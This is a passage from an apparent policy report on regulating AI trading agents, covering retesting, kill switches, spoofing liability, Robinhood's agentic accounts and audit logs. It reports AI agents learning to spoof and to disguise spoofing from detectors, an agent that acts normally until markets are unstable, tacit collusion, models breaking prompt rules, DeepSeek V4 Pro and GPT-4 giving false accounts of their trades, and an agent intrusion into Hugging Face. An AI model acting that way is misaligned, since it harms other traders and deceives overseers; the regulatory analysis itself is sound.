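Detecting a pattern also takes time, and an agent can repeat a half-second cycle thousands of times in a day. Under RTS 6, a firm can receive its spoofing alert the next morning. Enforcement takes longer, even when a regulator moves quickly. Chakraborty and Bhatia report in *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud* that the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) acted against a JPMorgan unit six days after the regulator's systems flagged trading in a closing auction. Their source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and the investigation was still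 open.

### Approving a strategy that changes itself

RTS 6 requires a firm to record each material change to its trading software, including who made it and who approved it. This works for a program that engineers update every few weeks, but if an agent keeps learning from its trades, its policy changes without anyone updating it.

In its guidance, ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. It says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

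Suppose each update increases the size of an agent's typical order by 0.5%, and the firm retests the agent whenever that size has changed by more than 10%. If the firm compares each version with the previous one, it will never retest, although orders will be 2.7 times as large after 200 updates. If it compares each version with the last one it tested, it will retest after 20 updates.

The firm also has to measure more than an agent's average order, which might stay the same while the agent cancels more often or its behaviour in a crash changes completely. Hall's imaginary agent Flo, which behaves normally until the market is unstable, would pass any comparison based on ordinary days.

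A firm could instead let a copy of the agent learn separately, then periodically test the copy and put it into service. This gives someone a fixed version to approve, but the version that trades is always somewhat out of date. Or the firm could let the agent change freely within set limits. It would then be approving the limits more than the strategy, and would have little protection against misconduct that the limits can't detect.

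When an agent uses a language model, the change may come from the model's supplier. ESMA says the trading firm remains fully responsible and should be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. It also suggests retesting when a firm replaces an outside supplier. An update to the current supplier's model could have the same effect on the agent's orders, so it makes sense to retest then too, provided the firm finds out about the update.

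Under rules that India's securities regulator, SEBI, announced in February 2025, retail customers can get trading algorithms only through a broker's software interface, and the provider acts as the broker's agent. Manoj Kumar, a SEBI executive director, said he foresaw no risks from retail algorithmic trading, according to Mint's *Regulator sees no risk in retail investors using algo trading* (2025).

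SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, has since sounded more cautious about AI agents. He said the "regulatory approach needs to adapt to changing technology" (NDTV Profit, *Agentic AI Relevant For Markets, Regulations Must Evolve, Says SEBI Chief*). His reported remarks didn't include a procedure for approving a strategy that retrains itself. A broker can check such an agent when a customer first connects it, but would need to keep checking as it learns.

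### Stopping one agent

A kill switch shouldn't depend on the agent to carry it out. A message telling a language model to stop trading is only another instruction, which the model could misinterpret or receive too late. The switch has to cancel the agent's orders and refuse new ones at the gateway they pass through. If the agent can also trade through another broker, or from a crypto wallet whose keys it holds, one broker's switch won't stop that trading.

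ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders immediately.

When a firm switches off an agent, it still holds the agent's positions. Suppose an agent buys £10 million of shares and is about to sell £10 million of futures to protect against a market fall. If the firm stops it between the two trades and the market falls 2%, the firm loses £200,000 on the shares, which the futures would have offset. Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped.

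RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without making the market disorderly, and to have arrangements for managing the orders and positions that remain. This can conflict with the duty to be able to cancel all orders at once. One compromise is to block any order that would increase the agent's position and let a simpler program, or a person, reduce it gradually. The firm would have to test that program too, because it would be used mostly in emergencies.

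### Stopping many agents at once

Switching off one market maker usually does little harm, because others are still quoting. Switching off many can remove most of the orders in the book. Suppose the best bids for a share are 300 at £100.00 and 600 at £99.99, followed by 1,000 at £99.90, and the midpoint is £100.01. Agents placed all of the bids at £100.00 and 500 of those at £99.99. An investor then wants to sell 400 shares:

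| | Average price received | Cost per share, compared with £100.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents still quoting | £99.9975 | 1.25p |
| Agents switched off | £99.9225 | 8.75p |

The investor pays seven times as much to sell, and the price falls by about 10p instead of 1p. If other firms have stop-loss limits, that fall could trigger more sales, so a stop meant to calm the market could cause the kind of fall it was supposed to prevent.

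Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked in June 2026 whether markets need an emergency brake that could "limit or stop trading market-wide" when malfunctioning AI sets off a collapse. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum, she listed this among the questions that simulations could explore, but did not propose such a brake (Breeden, 2026). She also thought that relying on a person to check everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic.

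An exchange that halts all trading in a share doesn't have to work out which orders came from agents. But a halt also stops investors who need to sell or to protect themselves, and trading may continue on other exchanges. Traders who expect a halt might rush to sell before it begins. A stop that applied only to agents would let everybody else continue, but in a thinner market, as in the example. Exchanges would also need to know which orders come from agents and which agents share the fault. RTS 6 makes each firm identify the algorithm behind its own orders, but this doesn't necessarily reveal that twenty firms are using the same model.

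The decision to stop would also have to be fast, and a false alarm would be costly. A large price fall might come from faulty agents or from real bad news, in which case the agents may be right to sell. Researchers could test a stop directly in simulated markets like those of Project Logos, by removing some or all of the agents during a fall and measuring how long the remaining traders take to replace the missing bids.

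## Proving misconduct when no person intended it

Controls outside the agent will miss some misconduct, and a regulator then has to prove an offence from the records. Many market offences depend on what somebody knew or intended. A human spoofer's repeated cancellations are good evidence of intent. A learning agent can produce the same pattern, as Byrd's did, without anyone at the firm choosing or noticing the strategy.

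Azzutti's law dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024), distinguishes four kinds of case: other people manipulate an AI system, a system does unintended harm in the way older trading software does, a person deliberately uses a system to manipulate the market, or a system manipulates the market autonomously. The law can treat a person who deliberately uses an agent to spoof much like one who types the orders. Autonomous manipulation is harder to deal with because there may be no person who intended it. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) summarizes a series of articles on this problem by Joseph Hall, a securities lawyer at the firm. He argues that liability depends on tracing conduct to people and judging what they intended and controlled.

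### Three tests for the same orders

The American ban on spoofing is probably the hardest of the main rules to apply to a learning agent, because it requires an intent to cancel the order. CFTC guidance (2013) interprets this as some degree of intent "beyond recklessness", which excludes accidental, negligent and even reckless trading. The offence is otherwise broad, since a single episode can be enough and a partial fill doesn't by itself clear the trader.

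To distinguish spoofing from cancelling in good faith, the CFTC looks at the market context and the person's trading pattern. With an agent, this evidence would show what the agent's policy does, but not that any person intended it. Byrd thought that an agent's inadvertent spoofing might fall outside the offence under the CFTC's guidance, and proposed codifying best practices for avoiding such spoofing.

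The neighbouring ban on disorderly trading around the close covers recklessness as well as intent. The CFTC defines recklessness as departing so far from ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the trader was unaware of what he was doing. The ban on violating bids or offers carries strict liability, but it doesn't apply where software automatically matches orders at the best price, so it is of little use against an agent on an ordinary electronic exchange.

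American anti-fraud rules also cover reckless conduct. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains that the CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits intentional or reckless use of a manipulative device or a scheme to defraud in commodity markets. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 is a similar rule for securities. The court decisions the CFTC cites describe recklessness under Rule 10b-5 differently. In 1977, a federal appeals court asked whether the defendant knew of the danger of misleading buyers or sellers, or whether the danger was so obvious that he must have been aware of it. In 2010, another federal appeals court put more weight on the defendant's actual state of mind.

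The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), which Britain kept in amended form after Brexit, defines manipulation first by an order's effect. Manipulation includes placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. It also includes trading that is likely to hold a price at an artificial level, which could cover an agent that inflates a price with real purchases. A trader has a defence if they had legitimate reasons for the orders and followed an accepted market practice. An annex lists indicators of manipulation, but they do not prove it by themselves.

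The regulation prohibits spreading false information through the media if the person who spread it knew, or ought to have known, that it was misleading. "Ought to have known" is close to a negligence standard. It might apply to a firm whose agent learns to profit from misleading social media posts.

Intention can still matter under this regulation. In *Lopez Gonzalez, Sheth and Urra v The FCA* (2025), a case before Britain's Upper Tribunal, three traders at Mizuho International challenged their bans and fines for spoofing Italian bond futures. The FCA relied on 233 occasions in June and July 2016 when, it said, the traders had displayed orders of at least 200 lots to help fill smaller orders on the other side. The tribunal found that all three had deliberately and dishonestly committed market abuse. It upheld the bans and set fines between £57,600 and £223,400.

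According to Linklaters' *Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case*, the tribunal first considered what signal the orders were likely to give, then whether that signal was false, meaning that it differed from what the trader intended. No records from the time explained the orders, so the tribunal inferred intention mainly from trading data. The traders said they had been gathering information or hedging trades they expected from clients. The tribunal didn't rule out such strategies in principle, but found them implausible explanations for these orders.

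It isn't clear what a court would compare the signal with if an agent had placed the orders. The ignorance of people at the firm would help the firm if the court asked what they intended, but would be irrelevant if it asked what the agent's policy was likely to do with the orders.

### A firm whose agent spoofs for two weeks

Suppose a firm trains an agent to maximise profit in a simulator where other traders react to its orders. The agent passes the firm's tests, which cover only losses and position limits. In its first ten trading days it completes 400 spoofing cycles and makes £60,000. Surveillance software sends an alert every morning to a shared inbox that nobody opens. Nobody at the firm wanted the agent to spoof or knew that it did.

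Now suppose a tester had told the head of trading that the agent placed large bids and cancelled nearly all of them once it had sold its shares, and the head of trading had seen the projected profit and deployed the agent anyway. The table shows how the three tests might apply to each version.

| Rule | Nobody knew | Head of trading had been warned |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Probably no offence | Arguable, and stronger if he was counting on the cancellations |
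| US anti-fraud rules | Arguable | Strong case for recklessness |
| EU and UK Market Abuse Regulations | Misleading signals, but uncertain whose intention counts | Strong case, with a greater risk of bans for individuals |

In the first version, the firm was careless and perhaps reckless, but under the CFTC's guidance neither is enough to prove spoofing. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the agent's policy counts as the firm's intent. According to LexBlog, the CFTC has consistently found firms responsible for algorithmic trading, but it is unclear how that precedent applies to a system that generates and withdraws orders by its own logic. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing law applies to AI, but did not explain how to establish intent.

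The anti-fraud rules give the regulator a better argument. The firm installed the alerts to detect manipulation, so ignoring them for two weeks looks worse than ordinary carelessness. The firm would reply that nobody can be aware of a danger described in an unopened email. This reply is stronger under the 2010 approach than under the 1977 one, where the regulator could say the danger was obvious. A court might also have to decide whether a firm knows something that only its software has recorded.

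The warning matters most in the United States. A manager who deploys an agent after hearing exactly how it makes money has at least accepted the risk of misleading other traders. Whether he also intended the cancellations depends on how specific the warning was. If the tester had said only that learning agents sometimes spoof, the manager would have known of a risk, which is closer to recklessness than to intent. Under the European rules, the warning would also affect the penalty. The Mizuho traders were banned because they were found to have acted dishonestly, and that would be hard to establish against a manager who knew nothing.

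The answer could also change during the two weeks. If a compliance officer opened the third alert and left the agent running, the case would be stronger for the rest of the period than for the first three days.

LexBlog's article cites no enforcement action against an agent that learned on its own to manipulate a market, and says the law will remain unclear until the CFTC issues guidance or brings such cases. In the Coscia and Mizuho cases, the traders chose the strategies themselves. A regulator can punish a firm for bad controls without deciding whether anyone intended to manipulate the market, as the SEC did with Knight.

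### Selling shares by changing an input

Insider dealing raises a different problem, because the person with the information and the agent that trades may be separate. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, imagines an executive who has told an agent to keep shares in his employer below 25% of his portfolio. The portfolio is worth £1 million and includes £250,000 of these shares. He moves £200,000 of cash to an account that the agent doesn't monitor. The shares are now 31% of what the agent can observe, so it has to sell £50,000 of them to get back to 25%.

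If the executive moved the cash to buy a house, he may have done nothing wrong. But suppose he knows that next week's results will be bad and moves the cash to trigger the sale. If the shares then fall 20%, he has avoided a loss of £10,000. He never gave an instruction to sell, but he may still have dealt on inside information. UK law prohibits dealing on it directly or indirectly, and using it to cancel or amend an existing order.

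This case is easier than the spoofing one because a person acted for a reason, and investigators can look for evidence of it. It doesn't require AI, since an old-fashioned trading formula would have the same weakness. Having given the instruction before he learned about the results may not protect the executive. UK law protects some trades that discharge a genuine earlier obligation, but he may have been free to change or withdraw a standing instruction to an agent.

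Rule 10b5-1 in the United States takes a similar approach. It can protect an insider's trades if they follow a fixed formula, or if another person who has no inside information has discretion over them, provided the insider keeps no influence over whether, when or how the trades happen. An executive who can trigger a sale by moving cash has kept some influence.

The agent might also have inside information that its owner has forgotten or never read. For example, a finance director's AI assistant may have access to board papers. If the same system manages her investments, it could sell her shares because of something in those papers. Mondaq advises keeping such information away from the trading agent and warns that using two separate products won't help if they share memory, credentials or data. Keeping the information separate would prevent some accidental breaches, but the director could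 still influence the trading agent herself.

UK law generally bars senior managers from trading during closed periods, whether or not they have inside information, and an agent could easily trade at the wrong time. In 2024 the FCA fined a former Wizz Air executive £123,500 for breaches that included trading in closed periods, although no AI was involved.

### Coordination without an agreement

Competition authorities usually look for an agreement between firms, or at least some contact that leads them to coordinate instead of deciding independently. The agents in Dou and colleagues' simulations kept profits high by reacting to past prices, with no agreement between them or their owners. If two firms' agents each buy three lots instead of four, there may be no agreement or contact for an authority to find.

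The rules on manipulation don't obviously help either. Both agents want their orders to fill, so neither is spoofing. An order for three lots gives no false signal, because the agent wants three lots. The Market Abuse Regulation covers people who act "in collaboration" to secure a dominant position over supply or demand, but that wording again suggests joint action.

Evidence about people could change the answer. If the two firms bought their agents from one supplier because it promised the agents would avoid competing with each other, an authority would have an arrangement to investigate. If one firm discovered the pattern by itself and left its agent running, the case would be much weaker. Warning the firm makes less difference than in the spoofing case, because a firm can know that a rival is cautious without having agreed with it to be cautious.

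### Inferring intent from how the firm built the agent

One proposal is to keep the intent requirement but look for intent in the firm's decisions about the agent. An investigator could examine the reward, the available actions, the training environment and what the firm did with test results. A firm that keeps a copy of its agent can also run it again, whereas the Mizuho tribunal had to reconstruct traders' intentions more than eight years later.

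*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) suggests checking whether an agent's orders could move prices during training, because otherwise the agent can't learn that manipulation is profitable. Orders can move prices in a simulated market that reacts to them, but not in a backtest, which replays recorded prices. An investigator might therefore be suspicious of a firm that used a reactive simulator, rewarded only profit and never checked for spoofing.

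However, a careful firm also needs a reactive simulator to test whether its agent manipulates prices. Training on recorded prices protects the firm only until the agent starts learning from real trades. The choice of simulator is therefore weak evidence of misconduct without evidence of what the firm did next.

Concealment can also be misleading evidence of intent. If a human trader disguises his spoofing as market making, the disguise suggests he knew it was wrong. But *The Agentic Regulator* describes a simulation in which a model that generated orders learned both to spoof and to hide it as legitimate market making. An agent trained against a detector could learn this simply because disguised spoofing earned more, and its owner might not know about the spoofing or the disguise.

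Another version attributes intention to the agent's conduct itself. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a way to decide when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. The agent would not become a legal person or be treated as conscious, and humans would remain responsible. The lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) summarise the proposal for civil cases in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*. They say it explains why autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

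For spoofing, such an approach might involve examining why displaying a large bid is profitable. Suppose the agent gains £90 on average when other traders react to the bid and loses £10 when they don't. This would suggest the policy uses the bid mainly as a signal. But an honest market maker can also benefit when others react to its orders, so the comparison wouldn't be conclusive. It would also be a large step to convict a manager of a crime of intent based on a calculation about software he didn't understand. The approach seems better suited to civil claims against firms.

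### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, liability would depend on whether the firm took reasonable care, so nobody would have to decide what the agent intended. In the invented case, the firm clearly didn't take reasonable care, because it ignored its own alerts and never tested for spoofing.

Azzutti identifies foreseeability and causation as problems for such rules. Foreseeability is less of an obstacle for spoofing now that Byrd has published an experiment in which an agent trained to make a profit learned to spoof. A firm could more plausibly say that it hadn't foreseen a strategy that no study had described. Causation may be harder to prove, because a trader who sold at a bad price would have to show that the agent's orders moved the price, even though hundreds of other orders arrived in the same minute.

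Strict liability would make the firm pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Suppose an agent earns its owner £30,000 a year but, after every reasonable test, is still expected to cost other traders £50,000. Under a negligence rule, the careful firm keeps the £30,000 and others bear the loss. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay £50,000 and wouldn't use the agent. But if only one case in five were detected, it would expect to pay £10,000 and would still use the agent.

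The main difficulty is defining the conduct without referring to intent. When the CFTC consulted on its guidance, a futures industry group complained that without a requirement of manipulative intent, many legitimate practices were "objectively indistinguishable" from prohibited ones. The CFTC rejected that requirement, but it could still distinguish spoofers from honest traders by their intent to cancel. If strict liability removed that test too, a market maker that withdrew three honest offers after bad news could be liable. Market makers might then display fewer orders, which would widen spreads for everyone.

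Azzutti proposes a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation and "multi-layered" liability, with criminal and administrative parts. A definition based on harm could cover strategies that don't resemble any known form of manipulation, perhaps including tacit coordination. A court would still have to distinguish harmful price movements from those that any large trade causes. One sensible division of liability would reserve criminal penalties for people who knew what the agent was doing, and let regulators recover profits from firms without proving that anyone knew. Under that division, the firm in the invented case would lose its £60,000, but nobody would go to prison.

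### Duties to test, and who should write them

In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue that AI trading can lead to manipulation or tacit collusion even when no person intends it, and that existing safeguards are inadequate. They want rules that apply both before and after an AI system is deployed and that are stricter for riskier uses. They wrote before the EU's AI Act was final, and they are more pessimistic than the FMSB, whose later view is that existing controls manage many of the risks.

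A duty to test for manipulation has a practical advantage over the other remedies because it discourages deliberate ignorance. If the law punishes firms mainly for what they knew, a firm may prefer not to test, because a test that reveals spoofing also creates evidence against it. A duty to test makes that choice an offence. A regulator could prove the breach from missing test records. If the firm did test but ignored a problem it found, the records would help to show intent.

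But a firm can pass the required tests and still deploy an agent that manipulates prices in some other way. It might also argue that passing them proves it took reasonable care. If that argument succeeded, injured traders would be worse off than under strict liability. Kolt (2026) objects more broadly that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways to control someone who acts on another's behalf, may not be effective for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt concludes that new technical and legal infrastructure is needed.

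Davis Polk quotes Joseph Hall as preferring prompt action by Congress to the "trial-and-error enforcement approach" that regulators took to crypto. Hall (2026) returned to the argument in September, two months after an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own.

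Hall wrote that earlier in the summer he had assumed it was hypothetical that a system would develop a manipulative strategy no human designed, or that systems would coordinate without any agreement among the people who deploy them. The Hugging Face intrusion makes it harder for a firm to claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent acting in ways its owner didn't want. But it was not a market offence, so it doesn't show that trading agents are developing such strategies or coordinating in this way.

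Legislation could settle which standard applies before a firm breaks it, whereas other firms learn the standard from enforcement only afterwards. But Congress would have to define the offence from mostly simulated examples. A definition based on Byrd's spoofing agent, for instance, might not cover an agent that manipulates a benchmark with real trades.

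## Who is responsible for an agent's trades

After choosing a standard of fault, a regulator still has to decide whom to apply it to. A private customer's agent may be one company's software running on another company's model, and its orders reach the exchange through a broker. The customer started the agent but may never have seen the disputed order.

### Robinhood's agentic accounts

The US broker Robinhood began offering accounts for AI agents on 27 May 2026. A customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI software use outside services, and puts money into a separate account for it. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate one. One suggested instruction is to buy $100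 of a share whenever its price falls 2% or more in a day. At first, agents could trade only shares. By mid-November, according to the comparison site Finder, they could also trade options and crypto, and customers could choose an agent in Robinhood's app instead of connecting their own.

Whether a person previews each order depends on the product. Under Robinhood's agreement for Cortex, a separate assistant, no order goes out until the customer taps a confirmation button. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes approvals for the agents inside the app as "turned on by default", so a customer has to opt out of them. Finder reports that Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents and that not every customer had them.

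A customer without that setting can only tell the agent to ask before placing an order. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and a separate tool that places the order. The instruction to ask first is a rule in a prompt, and the language models in the ReguSim experiment often broke such rules. An approval step in the broker's software doesn't depend on the agent following its prompt.

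The number of accounts grew from more than 70,000 by early July, according to The Information, to more than 150,000 by late September, according to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026). Finder's figure, also from Robinhood, is about 200,000 customers and over $1.6 billion of trading, or roughly $8,000 each. That is small for Robinhood, which had 28.9 million funded customers at the end of October and handled $325 billion of share trading that month, according to its operating data (Robinhood, 2026). The count also includes customers who approve every order, so it overstates the number of autonomous trading agents by an unknown amount.

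### One order and five participants

Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into an agentic account and connects an agent that a small software company built on another company's language model. The agent's mandate is to grow the account by trading small-company shares. It buys 1,000 shares at $1.00, then displays a bid for 3,000 more at $0.99. Other traders raise their bids, and the agent sells its 1,000 shares at $1.03 and cancels the large bid. It has made $30 using only the ordinary tools for placing and cancelling orders, in a sequence much like half of Coscia's spoofing cycle.

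| Participant | What it knows | What it can stop | Records it may hold | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The mandate and the account's activity | The agent, by disconnecting it | The conversation with the agent | Accepts all risk for the agent's orders |
| Agent developer | The instructions and tools around the model | The agent, for all its users | Prompts and commands | Depend on its own contract with the customer |
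| Model provider | The text that goes into and out of the model | A reply, or a user's access | The same text, until it is deleted | Depend on its own contract with the user or developer |
| Broker | The customer's identity, orders and cancellations | An order, before it reaches the market | Orders, trades and commands from the agent | Robinhood disclaims losses from the agent's decisions |
| Exchange | Orders from all its member brokers | Trading in the share, or a broker's access | The whole order book | Mainly govern its member brokers, not their customers |

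No participant can see both the agent's instructions and the whole order book. The exchange can check whether other bids rose after the agent's large bid appeared, but it has no record of why the agent placed it. The customer knows the instructions but probably won't notice the pattern. According to Finder, Robinhood sends a notification for every trade, but a cancelled bid isn't a trade. The cancellation should still appear in the account's activity, where the customer would have to connect it with the sale a moment earlier.

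The provider may be the only participant that could see many customers' agents reach the same decision at different brokers. Adoni (2026) reports in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* that nine of ten major brokers and platforms with such connections allow Claude. But to find a pattern, a provider would have to analyse its customers' conversations, which its contracts may forbid. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, names Anthropic as the provider and allows it to use the data only to provide the service to Robinhood. Watching for market abuse on Anthropic's own initiative might fall outside that purpose.

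The roles can also overlap. If the customer connects Claude's desktop app, the developer and the provider are the same company. With the in-app agent, Robinhood is the broker and also supplies the tools, the interface and the connection to the account. The employee terms nevertheless describe the agent's output as the model's and state that Robinhood "does not author or endorse" it. This disclaimer is reasonable for a bad stock pick, but less convincing if the agent misunderstood an order because Robinhood had described a tool badly.

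### What a disclaimer can settle

A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and for what those agents do. Since the launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) has also said that it doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents, and that customers must make sure their agents work as intended.

That is a demanding job for a private customer. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that agents may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Under the employee terms, scheduled tasks could run as often as once a minute, or 390 times in a normal US trading day, and could place trades each time. Customers' terms may differ, but anyone with a job faces the same practical problem in supervising a trading agent.

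Under the employee terms, stopping the agent would prevent new instructions but wouldn't cancel an order Robinhood had already received, so it is weaker than a kill switch. If the customer in the example disconnected the agent while its large bid was still open, the bid could fill and leave the account with $2,970 of unwanted shares.

Terms like these allocate losses between Robinhood and its customer. They don't bind the trader who bought at $1.03 because of the false bid, who has no contract with either of them. They also don't remove a broker's legal duties. The market access rule requires a broker to control the orders that enter the market through it, even if it doesn't control the agent that wrote them. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer Adoni interviewed, says "The AI did it" is "not a defence to inadequate surveillance".

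Employees who tested the agent had to accept responsibility for any spoofing or other manipulation "regardless of whether you intended it". Accepting those terms doesn't establish the intent to cancel orders that the American ban on spoofing requires, so a tester could owe Robinhood money under the contract for an agent's spoofing without having committed the offence.

### A trading firm and a crypto wallet

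A trading firm does most of these jobs itself. It sets the mandate, builds or commissions the agent, and may send orders directly to the exchange. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading require a person chosen by senior management to authorise each algorithm before it trades. In Britain, the FCA can act against a senior manager personally if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Hall likewise thought the manager who deployed an agent should answer for it.

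A manager may understand a neural network no better than Robinhood's customer does. But the manager can insist on tests, assign someone to read the alerts and delay the launch, while the customer can mostly just choose whether to use the agent. Holding the manager responsible is therefore more likely to change what happens before the trade.

An agent that holds the keys to a crypto wallet may not need a broker. It can trade through a program on a blockchain, and nobody has to verify its owner's identity, check its orders or freeze its account. The blockchain's public record of transactions is often more complete than what an outsider could get from a broker, but it lists wallet addresses without naming their owners.

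Michael Selig, who chairs the CFTC, raised this problem at the agency's Frontier Forum in October 2026. According to BTC-ECHO's *Vision der CFTC*, he said a refrigerator that buys groceries with its crypto earnings was no longer science fiction. Existing rules deal almost entirely with identifiable investors and financial firms, so he asked who would be responsible if such an agent made risky trades. The responsible party could be the household, the manufacturer or whoever wrote the trading software, and the household may not know it owns a trading agent.

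Selig has since described a way to bring regulated firms back into part of this market. The Block's *CFTC Chair Selig outlines how Hyperliquid and other onchain venues could enter* (2026) reports that blockchain platforms that want to offer derivatives to American retail traders must register as an exchange or work with a registered one. One platform, Backpack, had just obtained licences as a broker, an exchange and a clearing house, and would presumably have to identify its customers. The requirement doesn't cover agents that swap one token for another or trade on foreign platforms that don't serve Americans.

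### What the authorities have said

In April 2026 the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, called for clear rules on accountability before AI tools spread further in capital markets. According to the news agency ANP, the AFM wants the people who use these tools to remain responsible, however complex or opaque the model becomes. It considers constant human monitoring essential and wants guarantees that models won't exploit loopholes in the rules, hide problematic behaviour or break the law.

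This works well when the user is a trading firm with staff to monitor the agent. It is harder to apply to Robinhood, where the "user" could be the customer who wrote the mandate or the broker that offers the agent in its app. The AFM's emphasis on monitoring also seems to conflict with Breeden's doubts about relying on a person to check everything, though monitoring an agent as it trades is less demanding than approving each order.

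On 23 June, eight Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asking him to clarify the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and "AI agents themselves" (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). They also asked whether existing securities law is enough (Orrick, *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities*, 2026).

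In the letter, Foster and Sherman (2026) and six colleagues urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive technology. An agent inside a broker's app could have such a conflict and might, for example, favour products that pay the broker a higher commission, a risk that Aristidou also raises. Under the contract, the customer would still be responsible for the trade, even though the broker's interests had helped cause it.

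The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, reports finding no public reply as of 13 August. The SEC may have replied privately, but that wouldn't help brokers or customers work out their duties.

Guidance from other regulators leaves a similar gap. Finder reports that FINRA's 2026 oversight report treats agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk for brokers to manage, which suggests that FINRA expects more than a disclaimer. It is less clear how far this covers an agent the customer brings from elsewhere. The FCA's Mills Review discusses agents that steer consumers' financial choices but, according to Adoni, doesn't directly address trading by agents. ESMA's February guidance makes a trading firm fully responsible for an algorithm it outsources, but it was written for investment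 firms, not retail customers.

*AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that Selig has indicated the CFTC may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice. In October he suggested a "know your agent" check, modelled on the "know your customer" checks that banks and brokers carry out.

### Identifying an agent and limiting its authority

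"Know your agent" would establish whom an agent acts for. One way is to give each agent an identifier, record the person or company behind it, and attach the identifier to every order. The record could also include the developer and the model version.

This would tell Robinhood little new about a customer, because the broker has already verified the account holder. It would help the exchange more. If an agent bought shares through one broker and sold them to itself through another, a shared identifier would reveal that the same agent was on both sides of the trade. If agents at twenty brokers ran on the same model and all began selling, the exchange could see that they shared a model, which it would need to know to stop only those agents.

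Identifiers would help most with crypto wallets, where they are also hardest to enforce. A platform that nobody runs has no one to refuse orders from unidentified agents, and an owner can hide behind a shell company or present the agent as a person. Even a perfect identifier wouldn't settle how to divide responsibility. In the earlier example, it would lead a regulator to the customer, who neither wrote the agent's software nor knew about the bid.

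Scoped authority means allowing the agent to take only certain actions and having other software enforce those limits. Robinhood does this with the separate account. According to Finder, agents can't transfer crypto out of it or place options orders with several parts. If the account holds $5,000 and the agent can't borrow, the customer can't lose more than $5,000 on shares.

The same limit doesn't cap the harm to anyone else. In the example, the agent needed less than $4,000 to buy its shares and display the large bid, and several traders may have paid too much as a result. The agent's permission to read is also much wider than its permission to trade. An outside agent can see positions in every Robinhood account the customer has, and once the AI company receives that information, the AI company's terms apply to it, not Robinhood's. A narrower design would let the agent read only what its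 mandate requires.

### Whether records can explain a decision

Aristidou expects the first question in a court dispute to be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. She thinks a defensible system would preserve the original mandate, the data the agent received, the broker's checks and warnings, and the version of the agent that acted. She expects tamper-evident logs to become normal in financial markets.

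Such a log can be a chain of codes. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. Each new code is calculated from the previous code $h_{n-1}$ and the new entry $r_n$:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

Suppose the log has three entries: the mandate, the large bid and the cancellation. After a complaint, the developer adds "do not mislead other traders" to the mandate, which changes the first entry's code and therefore the other two. The developer can recalculate all three codes without leaving a trace unless someone outside the company kept a copy of the original third code. If the broker kept one, it can prove that somebody altered the log.

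The chain proves that entries haven't changed since the agent's software wrote them, but not that they were true or complete at the time. Companies may also keep their records for different periods. Under the employee terms, Robinhood keeps prompts, outputs and actions, while Anthropic deletes its copies according to its contract with Robinhood. The agent's memory of earlier conversations also affects what it does later, so a complete record would need to include that memory as it stood when the agent placed the order.

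A full record of an agent's actions doesn't explain its decisions. An agent can write down its reasons, but those may not be what caused the order. A tamper-evident log would have preserved DeepSeek V4 Pro's claim that its order was compliant and GPT-4's denials about the merger tip.

Rerunning a decision provides better evidence of why an agent traded than the agent's own explanation. Suppose an agent sold shares after reading a confidential email and claims that it sold to reduce risk. An investigator with the same model and inputs could run the decision 100 times with the email and 100 times without it. If the agent sells 80 times with the email and 15 times without it, the email very probably affected the sale. A single rerun would prove little. Adoni reports that in recent real-money contests, models made very different decisions when given the same instructions.

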